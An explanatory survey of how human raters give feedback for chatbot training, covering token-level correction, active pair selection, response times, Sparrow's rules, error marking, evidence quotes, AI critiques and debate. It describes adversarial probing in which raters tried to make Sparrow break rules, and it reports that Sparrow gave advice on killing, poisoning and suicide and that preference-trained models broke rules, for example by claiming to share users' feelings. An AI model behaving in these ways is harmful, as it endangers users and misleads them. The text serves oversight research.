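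Correcting a reply at its first wrong word gives a rater some of the control of editing with less typing. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this made by StepFun, a Chinese AI company. The rater reads until the first unsuitable word or word fragment, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely candidates or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The rater repeats this until the answer is acceptable. In reply A, the rater could change "never" to "sometimes" and let the model rewrite the rest of the legal advice.

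The StepFun team compared onPanda with two other tools, one for ranking four answers and one for post-editing, which means rewriting the model's answer by hand. Three raters worked on 21 prompts asking for descriptions of images. The prompts were split into three groups, and the methods rotated so that each prompt went through all three methods but no rater handled the same prompt twice. The raters also scored their workload from 0 to 10 on a version of the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

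| Measure | Correction at first wrong word | Ranking four answers | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 336 s | 681 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 684 s | 711 s |
| Workload | 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.43 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Mean time per pair | 69 s | 114 s | 749 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable final answer | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

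The time per pair is the mean time divided by the number of pairs. The median times for correction and ranking are only six seconds apart, so correction was hardly faster on a typical prompt. The means differ because ranking took a very long time on a few hard prompts. One rater complained that ranking "forced me to hold a very long context in mind". Post-editing was slow partly because an error often recurs later in an answer and the rater has to fix it each time, whereas after an early correction the model usually continues in line with it.

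Time per pair makes correction look more efficient than it is, because its pairs typically compare the accepted answer with earlier versions of the same answer. These pairs share a winner and much of their text, so they overlap at least as much as the pairs in a ranking. A clearer advantage of correction is that the corrected answer stays close to the policy's own writing. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, was 36% higher for post-edited answers than for the model's own, but only 1% higher for corrected ones.

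These results come from three raters employed by the company that built the tool, and they cover one model and one kind of task. The team compared whole tools, so a better screen layout may account for some of the gain. They also haven't tested whether the corrections make a better chatbot. People often disagree about which word is the first wrong one. When four people corrected the same answers, two of them chose exactly the same position only 31% of the time, and came within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. The method suits answers with few errors. In StepFun's production work, the median session took under two minutes for images and audio but 31 minutes for the records of AI agents.

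### Asking fewer questions

Developers can also save raters' time by choosing which comparisons to show them. For *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind generated 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and asked about just one. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each predicting the rater's choice, and picked the pair on which the predictions varied most. For one prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

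An average prediction of 50% can come from networks that agree or from networks that differ. If all 100 networks give answer A a 50% chance of being chosen, the rater's choice doesn't help show which network is right. If half give it 90% and half give it 10%, the choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half to trust.

With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices matched ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the chatbot and the reward model after every 64 choices. The team also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices. A more serious limitation is that the choices came from another reward model instead of people. They were generated with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the simulation left out fatigue and misread answers. An older experiment with real people, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), also found that well-chosen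 questions speed up learning, but its participants judged robot movements.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and match or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the data. The two papers have different aims. Near-ties help make the reward model's scores more precise, while clear contrasts make good examples for fine-tuning the chatbot. Near-ties also have a drawback with human raters, who are less likely to make the same choice again when their preference is slight.

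The best form of feedback may also change during training. In simulated grid worlds, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found demonstrations most informative at the start and comparisons more useful later, the same order that InstructGPT followed.

### Using response time

A rater's hesitation might show how strong a preference is without any extra question. Response times are "essentially free to collect", as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) puts it. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If a is the distance to either threshold, v is the strength of the preference and the noise has a standard size, then:

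P(picks the preferred answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh approaches 1 as its input grows. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a score difference of 2av, so the theory makes the same predictions about choices as the standard model and adds predictions about time. With a at 1, a preference of strength 3 produces the expected choice 99.8% of the time, and one of strength 6 almost always does. Choices are therefore nearly the same for both strengths, but the average time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17 units. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to groups by letting v differ between raters.

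Because some people read faster than others, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within each rater's work and uses just their order. With simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training. It failed on 227 crowdworkers' real judgements of chatbot answers. The team suspects that the recorded times included other work, such as writing justifications.

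A more basic problem is that long answers take time to read and check. Short times may indicate strong preferences between snacks or pictures, which people can see all at once. But a rater reading a chatbot's answer can spot a typing error at a glance and may need several minutes to confirm that a drug dose is dangerous, so the more important preference takes longer.

In the same data, agreement between raters was a better guide to how strong a preference was. When Kaufmann and colleagues treated unanimous preferences as stronger than split ones, they matched the results of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But four people judged each pair, so a developer who normally pays for one judgement per pair would spend more on raters even with fewer pairs.

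## What changes when one overall judgement is split into separate rules?

Two raters can both notice that reply A to the tenant is warmer and reply B is more accurate, but vote for different replies because they weigh these qualities differently. The reward model then receives contradictory labels.

Task decomposition means splitting one overall judgement into smaller ones, by criterion or by piece of material. When developers split by criterion, they ask the rater several narrower questions, such as whether the reply gives legal advice, and decide for themselves how much each answer should count. DeepMind tried this in 2022 with its chatbot Sparrow.

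### Sparrow's 23 rules

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they divided these goals into 23 rules. Each rule is a short requirement that an answer either meets or breaks, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Others forbid pretending to have a body, endorsing conspiracy theories or repeating things unnecessarily. Twenty-two of the rules are specific, and the other is a general rule against harm that the team added for an experiment.

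Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model behind Sparrow, rarely wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it. The team therefore based the harm rules on published research into harmful language, and the helpfulness rules on mistakes the early chatbot often made. A legal expert at DeepMind helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

Raters would see a different rule for each conversation, so each rule had to make sense without the others. Some rules include their own exceptions. For example, the rule on legal advice forbids specific advice but allows answers to general questions about the law. Reply A probably breaks this rule when it says that landlords can never charge for late rent. Reply B probably doesn't, because it explains that fees depend on the agreement and local law. The warmth of A's message doesn't affect either judgement.

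Applying a written rule still takes judgement. In one published conversation, a participant described a red, watering eye and asked whether it could be infected. Sparrow answered that, according to the internet, the eye could be infected, but that Sparrow wasn't a doctor and the participant should see one. The participant marked this answer as probably breaking the rule on medical advice, but Glaese and colleagues present it as an example of Sparrow avoiding a diagnosis.

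### Probing for one rule at a time

Raters did two jobs. In the first, they chose the best of several replies, in the usual way. In the second, called adversarial probing, each participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to break or follow.

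Probing produced 14,576 dialogues. Raters marked a violation in 41% of the 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, and in 8% of the ratings for the rule on legal advice. The rule against sexual aggression had only 284 ratings, because the team limited how much upsetting material raters would see.

Naming a rule also directs people to problems they might not otherwise think of. In a later test, participants who targeted one specific rule got the chatbot to break it more often than participants who looked for harm in general. The difference was particularly clear for financial advice, even though the second group's instructions listed the specific rules.

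### A reward model that reads the rule

The team trained a second reward model on these ratings, alongside the one for preferences. It takes in a dialogue followed by the text of a rule, and predicts whether a rater would say that Sparrow followed it. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can cover all 23. The rule comes near the end, so the computer processes the dialogue only once and reuses that work for every rule. Raters also labelled individual rules for Google's earlier chatbot LaMDA, but its developers didn't use the separate labels to reduce violations.

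Sparrow uses the two reward models in two ways. When a user asks a question, it drafts eight answers, four of them based on web searches, and sends the one with the highest combined score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_avg))) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the answer's preference score, r_avg is the average preference score, and p_1 to p_n are the predicted probabilities that the answer follows each of the n rules. The first factor is 0.5 for an answer with an average preference score and 0.73 for one that scores a point higher. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

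One broken rule can have little effect on this score. Suppose there are 20 rules, and an answer almost certainly follows 19 (0.99 each) and almost certainly breaks one (0.01). The geometric mean is 0.79, compared with 0.99 for an answer that follows all 20. If the rule-breaking answer is also a point more appealing than average, its score is 0.73 × 0.79, or 0.58. It beats an average answer that breaks nothing, which scores 0.50. If the more appealing answer broke two rules, its score would fall to 0.46 and the average answer would win.

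During training, the reward is a sum:

reward = preference score + average rule score − length and format penalties

The preference and rule scores have different ranges, so the team rescales each by its recent mean and standard deviation before combining them. As a result, a violation lowers the combined score more when violations are rare. If the average rule score is usually 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an answer at 0.92 is two and a half standard deviations below the mean and would need an unusually high preference score to make up for it.

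### Why preferences alone increased rule-breaking

When Glaese and colleagues trained a version of their chatbot on preferences only, raters liked its answers much more than the original's, but it also broke more rules. Such training discourages a violation only if raters notice it and mind. Raters may not mind, for example, when a chatbot breaks a rule by claiming to share the user's feelings, since this can make it pleasant to talk to. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done a rule task, and the team suspects that they sometimes picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.

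Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict directly. A chatbot that answers every question with "I can't answer that" breaks no harm rules but is useless, while one that always tries to help will sometimes break a harm rule, for example by giving a diagnosis. Bai and colleagues had found the same tension in Anthropic's assistant.

Adding the rule reward and including hostile conversations in training each reduced violations. The version with both had the fewest, and raters still clearly preferred it to the original dialogue model. In the final tests, participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations. The original model broke rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind (2022).

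Training didn't reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The smaller amount of data for some rules can't fully explain this, since the rules on medical and legal advice each had over 1,000 ratings, about twice as many as the rule on threats. The team also suggests that web searches contributed. When a user asked how to sue somebody over a slap, Sparrow found a page on the subject and passed on its advice.

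### Specific rules against one general rule

To test whether specific rules were worth using, Glaese and colleagues compared them with a general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". They collected 1,078 new dialogues. Participants tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule in 538 of them and the general rule in the other 540. New raters then judged every dialogue against every rule, with two people answering each question independently. To avoid fatigue, nobody judged more than five rules per dialogue.

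For a fair comparison, the team merged the answers on specific harm rules into one verdict, which was "yes" if any of those rules had been broken. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.53 for the merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47–0.59) and 0.37 for the general question (0.29–0.46). The intervals do not overlap, but only barely.

The team also trained two classifiers to predict whether a dialogue broke any rule. One estimated the risk of violation for each rule in turn and used the highest estimate as its overall prediction. The other made a single prediction of safe or unsafe. The team compared them by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen rule-breaking dialogue a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

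| Training data | Classifier that reads each rule | Single safe-or-unsafe classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that was given the rules did better with half the data than the other classifier did with all of it. This would benefit raters, because they would have to produce and read fewer harmful conversations.

### Did the splitting cause the improvement?

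Neither result shows that splitting the question was what helped, because merging the answers into one verdict also affects agreement. Suppose one rater marks a remark as an insult and another marks it as an identity attack. They disagree about both rules, but their merged verdicts agree that a rule was broken. Merging can also reduce agreement, since a rater who answers 20 questions has 20 chances to make a mistake. If a rater wrongly flags each rule 2% of the time, a harmless dialogue has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

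The merged verdict also combined several people's answers, because each person could judge at most five of the specific rules, and combined answers are usually more reliable than one person's. The Spearman–Brown formula, used in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings as k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a), where a is the reliability of one rating. If a is 0.37, an average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.54, and an average of four has 0.70. The formula applies only roughly here, because the raters judged different rules instead of answering the same question. Still, asking a few more people the general question might have raised agreement as much as splitting it did.

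The rule-by-rule results are mixed too. Agreement on the general rule was in the middle of the range for individual rules, and agreement on some of the subtler ones, such as the rule against microaggressions, was low. A narrow rule helps only if people can easily recognise a violation.

The classifiers differed in design as well as in labels. One took the rules as input and produced its answer as text, so it could draw on what Chinchilla had already learned about threats or financial advice. The other used a new output layer, which had to learn to recognize "unsafe" dialogue from fewer than 400 examples. A fairer test would have trained the first design with one general rule and the merged labels. Both classifiers also learned from answers to the specific questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether answers to the general question would have made worse training data.

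### Harms that no rule covered

A list of specific rules can leave gaps. Glaese and colleagues looked for them in 566 dialogues in which participants had probed the general rule. They picked out 36 where the participant or both later raters saw harm, but the two raters hadn't both marked the same specific rule as broken. A team member confirmed that 19 of these, about 3% of all the dialogues, showed a new kind of harm. In five, the chatbot advised on killing or poisoning people, and in three, on suicide.

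These are serious omissions from a list drawn up with the help of published research. Other cases among the 19 are less clear, such as a racially motivated slander, which the rule against identity attacks seems to cover, and a claim that climbers don't need breathing apparatus on Everest, which a few people have climbed without it. But the search covered only dialogues where the ratings conflicted in certain ways, so it may have missed other new harms. A general question is therefore still useful for finding further specific rules.

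Some problems don't show up in any single dialogue. A chatbot can follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Training slightly increased Sparrow's bias on Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to gender. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype.

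### What splitting costs

Each extra rule takes a little time to answer, but rereading the dialogue takes more. With 20 rules and a limit of five per sitting, covering them all takes four sittings. Getting two opinions on each rule therefore requires eight readings of the dialogue, compared with two for a single general question. If each reading takes two minutes and each answer takes 15 seconds, the 20 rules take 26 minutes of rater time and the general question takes four and a half.

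Glaese and colleagues required this extra reading only for the experiment. Normally, a participant who had just finished a probing conversation rated it against the rule they had been trying to break, so they had nothing more to read. The ratings for all the rules total about 27,500, or roughly two per dialogue, whereas rating every dialogue once against all 23 rules would have taken about 335,000. The rule reward model supplies the missing ratings by applying what it has learned about a rule to dialogues that nobody rated for it.

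This saves a lot of work, but a rater who is trying to get legal advice out of the chatbot and receives an insult may never report it. Raters also aren't neutral, because they have just spent a conversation trying to produce a violation. And since the reward model predicts the missing ratings, its mistakes on a rule with few examples can go unnoticed.

### How specific should a rule be?

A more specific rule is usually easier to apply because the rater has less to interpret. "No insults" could become separate rules about insulting the user, other individuals and public figures. But each split adds to the number of rules, and Glaese and colleagues believe that people can't keep more than a handful in mind at once. If raters check five rules per reading, going from 20 rules to 40 raises the number of readings needed for two opinions on each rule from 8 to 16.

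The team chose the limit of five by judgement and didn't test other numbers, though they point out that experiments could settle the question. The best number probably depends on the material. Five rules about tone may be manageable in a short chat, while one rule about factual accuracy could fully occupy a rater checking a long report.

The reward model has a similar limit. It handled 23 rules well, but the team expected that hundreds or thousands would require changes to its design.

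### Marking errors by type

Raters can also judge each criterion separately and mark each fault where it occurs. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this on answers to factual questions. Raters received the question and some source passages. They marked any text in the answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then any that was false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether the answer left out important information, and wrote a corrected version.

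The researchers trained three reward models, one for each type of error. The first scored every clause, the second every sentence and the third the whole answer. In one example, the chatbot wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly says that it boils at a lower temperature there. With separate rewards, the first sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second gets +0.5. A single overall reward of −0.35 would penalize the true sentence as well as the false one.

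Workers spent about six minutes on each question and earned about $1.65, whether they marked errors or gave preferences. Wu and colleagues conclude that the finer feedback costs no more. However, workers giving preferences compared four answers in that time, while those marking errors covered one, so marking errors took four times as long per answer. The workers marking errors spent part of that time writing the correction. Writing a full answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

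Two workers rarely marked exactly the same stretch of text. They agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. Workers found 75% of the answers incomplete, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 37.5% of the time, and 85% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.60. About half the clauses were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, which puts alpha for that question near 0.66. Both values are above Sparrow's 0.53, though the questions were narrower and the workers had the source passages in front of them.

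The chatbot trained on marked errors made fewer errors of all three types than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Overall preferences were closer, with workers preferring its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other chatbot's in 24.5%. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins against 49, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. As with Sparrow, training on preferences made one fault worse, and this time the chatbot wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than the model it started from.

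### Changing the weights afterwards

A rater who gives one overall preference decides how much accuracy matters compared with brevity, and nobody can change that decision later. If raters judge each rule separately, developers can change the weights without collecting new ratings. Glaese and colleagues call this a key practical advantage of their rules, though their own formulas weight every rule equally.

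Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, left the other two weights alone and trained the chatbot again using the same human ratings. Its answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that their reward model classified as factually sound rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of clauses it classified as relevant fell from 64% to 43%.

Splitting the judgement into rules makes the choice of weights explicit, but someone still has to choose them, and any criterion left out has a weight of zero. When Wu and colleagues left out the relevance reward, the chatbot copied long stretches of the source passages and its answers grew by about 76%. When they left out the accuracy reward instead, it answered briefly and invented facts.

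### Does splitting help raters agree?

The effect of splitting the judgement depends on the criteria. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness with asking a single question about overall preference. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, but only 61.7% on overall preference. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of it when the questions were separate and less than 80% when they weren't. But two raters give the same full verdict only if they agree on both questions, which would happen 46% of the time if the two kinds of agreement were independent.

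Checklists of concrete items seem to work well. In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), raters of computer-generated medical notes recorded whether each item from the consultation was present and correct, and how important it was. They agreed with each other much more than raters had under an earlier method, though the data and the number of raters also differed.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who marked students' written answers on economics and medicine often agreed more on the overall score than on the individual criteria, perhaps because they expected different things from the students. A rater who is strict about sources and lenient about argument can reach the same total as one with the opposite habits. Splitting the score reveals disagreement that the total hides, which helps anyone who wants to improve the criteria, but it doesn't make the raters more consistent.

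### Recent measurements of time and accuracy

Marking faults may add little work for raters who already have to read closely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people chose between pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to explain why. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone. The researchers suggest that raters have to think through these reasons anyway.

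The extra 36 seconds seems too short for the added work. Raters highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four boxes for each, or about 40 ticks in all. They may have spent less time deliberating because they marked the text as they read. Raters agreed moderately on their choices, with a chance-corrected score of 0.47, but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues treat these differences as a sign that people's preferences vary, since nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault.

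The marks still made useful training data. A language model rewrote each disliked passage in turn, producing a chain of gradually improved answers. Raters preferred a chatbot trained on these chains to one trained on the original choices by 169 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 247. Both chatbots were small models, and part of the gain presumably came from the rewriting.

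Lawyers took much longer when they judged by separate criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric or compared three answers in pairs. The median time was 4.73 minutes for a rubric score and 1.92 minutes for a comparison.

The three studies timed different units of work, so the table gives all times in minutes per answer. The *JudgmentBench* figure is based on the assumption that each judgement took the median time and that three comparisons cover three answers.

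| Study | Overall judgement | Split judgement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| *JudgmentBench* | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The lawyers' extra time didn't make their verdicts more accurate. The researchers knew which answer was supposed to be better because they had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. Lawyers chose the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons. Rubric scores put the better answer first in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the pairs were tied. The criteria may have covered points that every answer included, while the levels differed in qualities such as depth and nuance.

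Length explains much of the difference. The better answers were usually longer, and the researchers tested the effect by reversing which answer was longer in 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers' success rate in comparisons would fall to about 56%, barely above the rubric's 54%. This correction may be too large, because a thorough legal answer often has to be long. But the comparisons don't record whether a lawyer was rewarding thoroughness or just length, so a developer would need to ask separate questions to find out.

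## Do evidence, smaller pieces or AI critiques help raters judge better?

Narrower questions help raters see what to look for, but they don't supply missing knowledge. A rater who doesn't know whether landlords can charge for late rent still won't know when it is a separate question on a form. Developers have tried to help by quoting a source beside the answer, giving raters less to read, and having another model point out possible faults.

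### Quoting a source beside the answer

When Sparrow searched the web, raters saw its answer alongside the passage it had used. The passage was a fragment of one search result, about 500 characters long, and takes roughly 20 seconds to read. In the comparison task, two of the four candidate replies came with a passage and two didn't. Before raters saw any replies, Glaese and colleagues asked them whether the AI should search the internet. Raters then judged whether each reply was plausible. They also judged whether the passage supported the reply or, if there was no passage, whether facts from the internet could support it. Raters therefore answered nine questions before choosing the best reply.

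"Supported" is easier to judge than "true" because everything the rater needs is on the screen. To judge whether a claim is true, a rater has to find sources, decide which ones to trust and resolve any conflicts between them. If reply B quotes a housing charity's website to support what it tells the tenant about late fees, a rater can confirm the match in seconds without knowing any tenancy law. But the reply would still count as supported even if the page were ten years old, described another country's law or gave an exception in the next sentence.

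Raters found 78% of Sparrow's evidence-backed answers both plausible and supported, compared with 61% for an untrained version that always searched. The rate depends a lot on the test. On the test used for GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations, a version of Sparrow that had to search every time scored 54% and GopherCite scored 59%.

Some members of the team also used outside sources to check the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model, which had no access to evidence. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% for the original model. If only "true" counts, the figures fall to 63% for Sparrow and 44% for the original model. Almost a fifth of Sparrow's answers were false or mostly false, in conversations where nobody had been asked to trick it.

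Evidence may not account for the whole improvement, because Sparrow also had more training and picked the best of eight drafts. The team members could presumably tell which chatbot they were rating, since only Sparrow quoted sources. The check also measured the chatbot's accuracy, not whether the passages made raters more accurate.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 online workers to choose between two answers to a question about a story, usually science fiction of about 5,000 words. Workers had only 90 seconds with the story. In one condition they saw nothing else, and in another they also saw short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer. The quotations made workers more accurate and cut their median time from 69 to 54 seconds.

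The quotations helped even though half of them supported the wrong answer. Workers saw quotations for both sides and could click on any of them to read it in context, so they didn't have to rely on one side's selection. Sparrow's raters saw just one passage for each answer. Glaese and colleagues call this a key limitation, and didn't investigate whether the sources were trustworthy.

### Judging a book in pieces

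A quotation is little help to a rater who needs to know the whole of a long text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels. People took more than 12 hours on average to read one book, so collecting thousands of judgements of whole-book summaries would have been impractical.

The team split up the reading instead. A program cut each book into about 200 sections, and the model summarised each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, typically after four rounds. Raters compared two summaries of the same input at a time and judged them only against that input. For the original sections, they spent about two and a half minutes reading and a minute and a half on each comparison.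 Because they usually made three comparisons per section, the average was under two minutes per comparison.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

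Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors build up between levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, which the wider chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the short section and wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. At the next level, the rater has to judge against text that includes this proposal, and would be right to prefer a summary that mentions such an important event. The final summary can therefore be wrong even if every rater judges correctly.

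Omissions build up in the same way. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping an important plot point, the chance that it survives all four rounds is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Some important things never get into even the first round of summaries. For example, small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor to mention in a section's summary, even if together they form the book's main theme.

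Raters also judged less well at higher levels, and they agreed with each other less when the summaries they were judging against were less coherent. This may help explain why training on all levels worked no better than training on just the first part of each book, though Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, including a bug.

One solution would be to let raters at the higher levels look back at the original text. The team liked this idea but didn't try it, partly because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and partly because it would have made the raters' work harder. Splitting an AI agent's record into pieces could cause similar problems, because a harmful step can look harmless on its own.

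### Models that point out faults

A rater given a critique still judges the whole answer but gets suggestions about where to look. This helps only if faults are easier to confirm than to find. A rater may take an hour to notice that a program fails on an empty file, but only a few seconds to check once someone has pointed it out.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help raters find faults in summaries that answer a question about a passage. They asked raters to list every fault they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including misleading ones with a planted fault that was hard to spot. The person who wrote each misleading summary then checked whether raters had found the planted fault and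 whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted fault | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Raters with help found many more real faults. They also made about 70% more invalid criticisms, because they made more criticisms overall and the share that were valid hardly changed. In an earlier trial, raters spent about 6.3 minutes per summary with or without the help of eight critiques.

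All the summaries in the table contained a deliberate fault, so these figures don't show how often AI critiques make people reject good work. Raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% when given AI critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower rating may be more accurate, or reading eight critiques may make any summary look worse.

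The team had first tried giving critiques to raters who were comparing answers, a task closer to what most reward models need. Raters worked faster, but AI critiques improved their accuracy so little that the gain could have been chance. Critiques written by people clearly improved accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of five unaided raters, so a rater would have been marked wrong for acting on an AI critique that revealed a fault most people miss.

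### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques identifying mistakes in Python programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several AI critiques of the altered program alongside their own description. They agreed with each other more when they had at least one known bug to check the critiques against than when they had none. The rest of the training followed the usual cycle of reward model and reinforcement learning.

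For comparison, other contractors from the same pool wrote critiques by hand. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. The team attributes this mainly to people making fewer comments. Many also didn't know the specialised Python libraries involved. For ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the AI's to the human's 63% of the time.

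CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. Their rate of false or trivial complaints was lower than CriticGPT's but higher than that of people working alone.

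A longer list of complaints catches more real bugs but also includes more false ones. The team could adjust this balance by having CriticGPT write several critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which included a bonus for each extra comment. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting data and training a chatbot separately for each setting.

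In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% that poorly.

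This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped raters. The 24% comes only from answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. A persuasive but false critique could also have raised the figure. CriticGPT was still useful for choosing which answers to check again, since about one in four of those reviews found a serious problem, but the rest took up raters' time without finding one.

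McAleese and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the assisted judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot, but warned that critics might also introduce new biases.

### When arguments don't help

In a third condition of the story experiment, workers saw the quotations together with a written argument for each answer. The writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they had defended, even if it was wrong. Workers were slightly less accurate with the arguments than with the quotations alone. Those who said they read the arguments did no better than those who said they ignored them. The quarter who said they distrusted the arguments were about as accurate as the rest.

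Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because neither writer had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but workers again did about equally well with or without arguments.

The short time limit makes these tests unlike most rating work, although pilot tests with 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same results. Later experiments were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews them and reports that debates about the same kind of stories can help judges who can't see the text, but help less when judges can see it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the debaters' quotations.

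Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge, using AI models in both roles. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its answer. In some trials, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The judge decided whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the judge did better with a critic, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the judge didn't improve.

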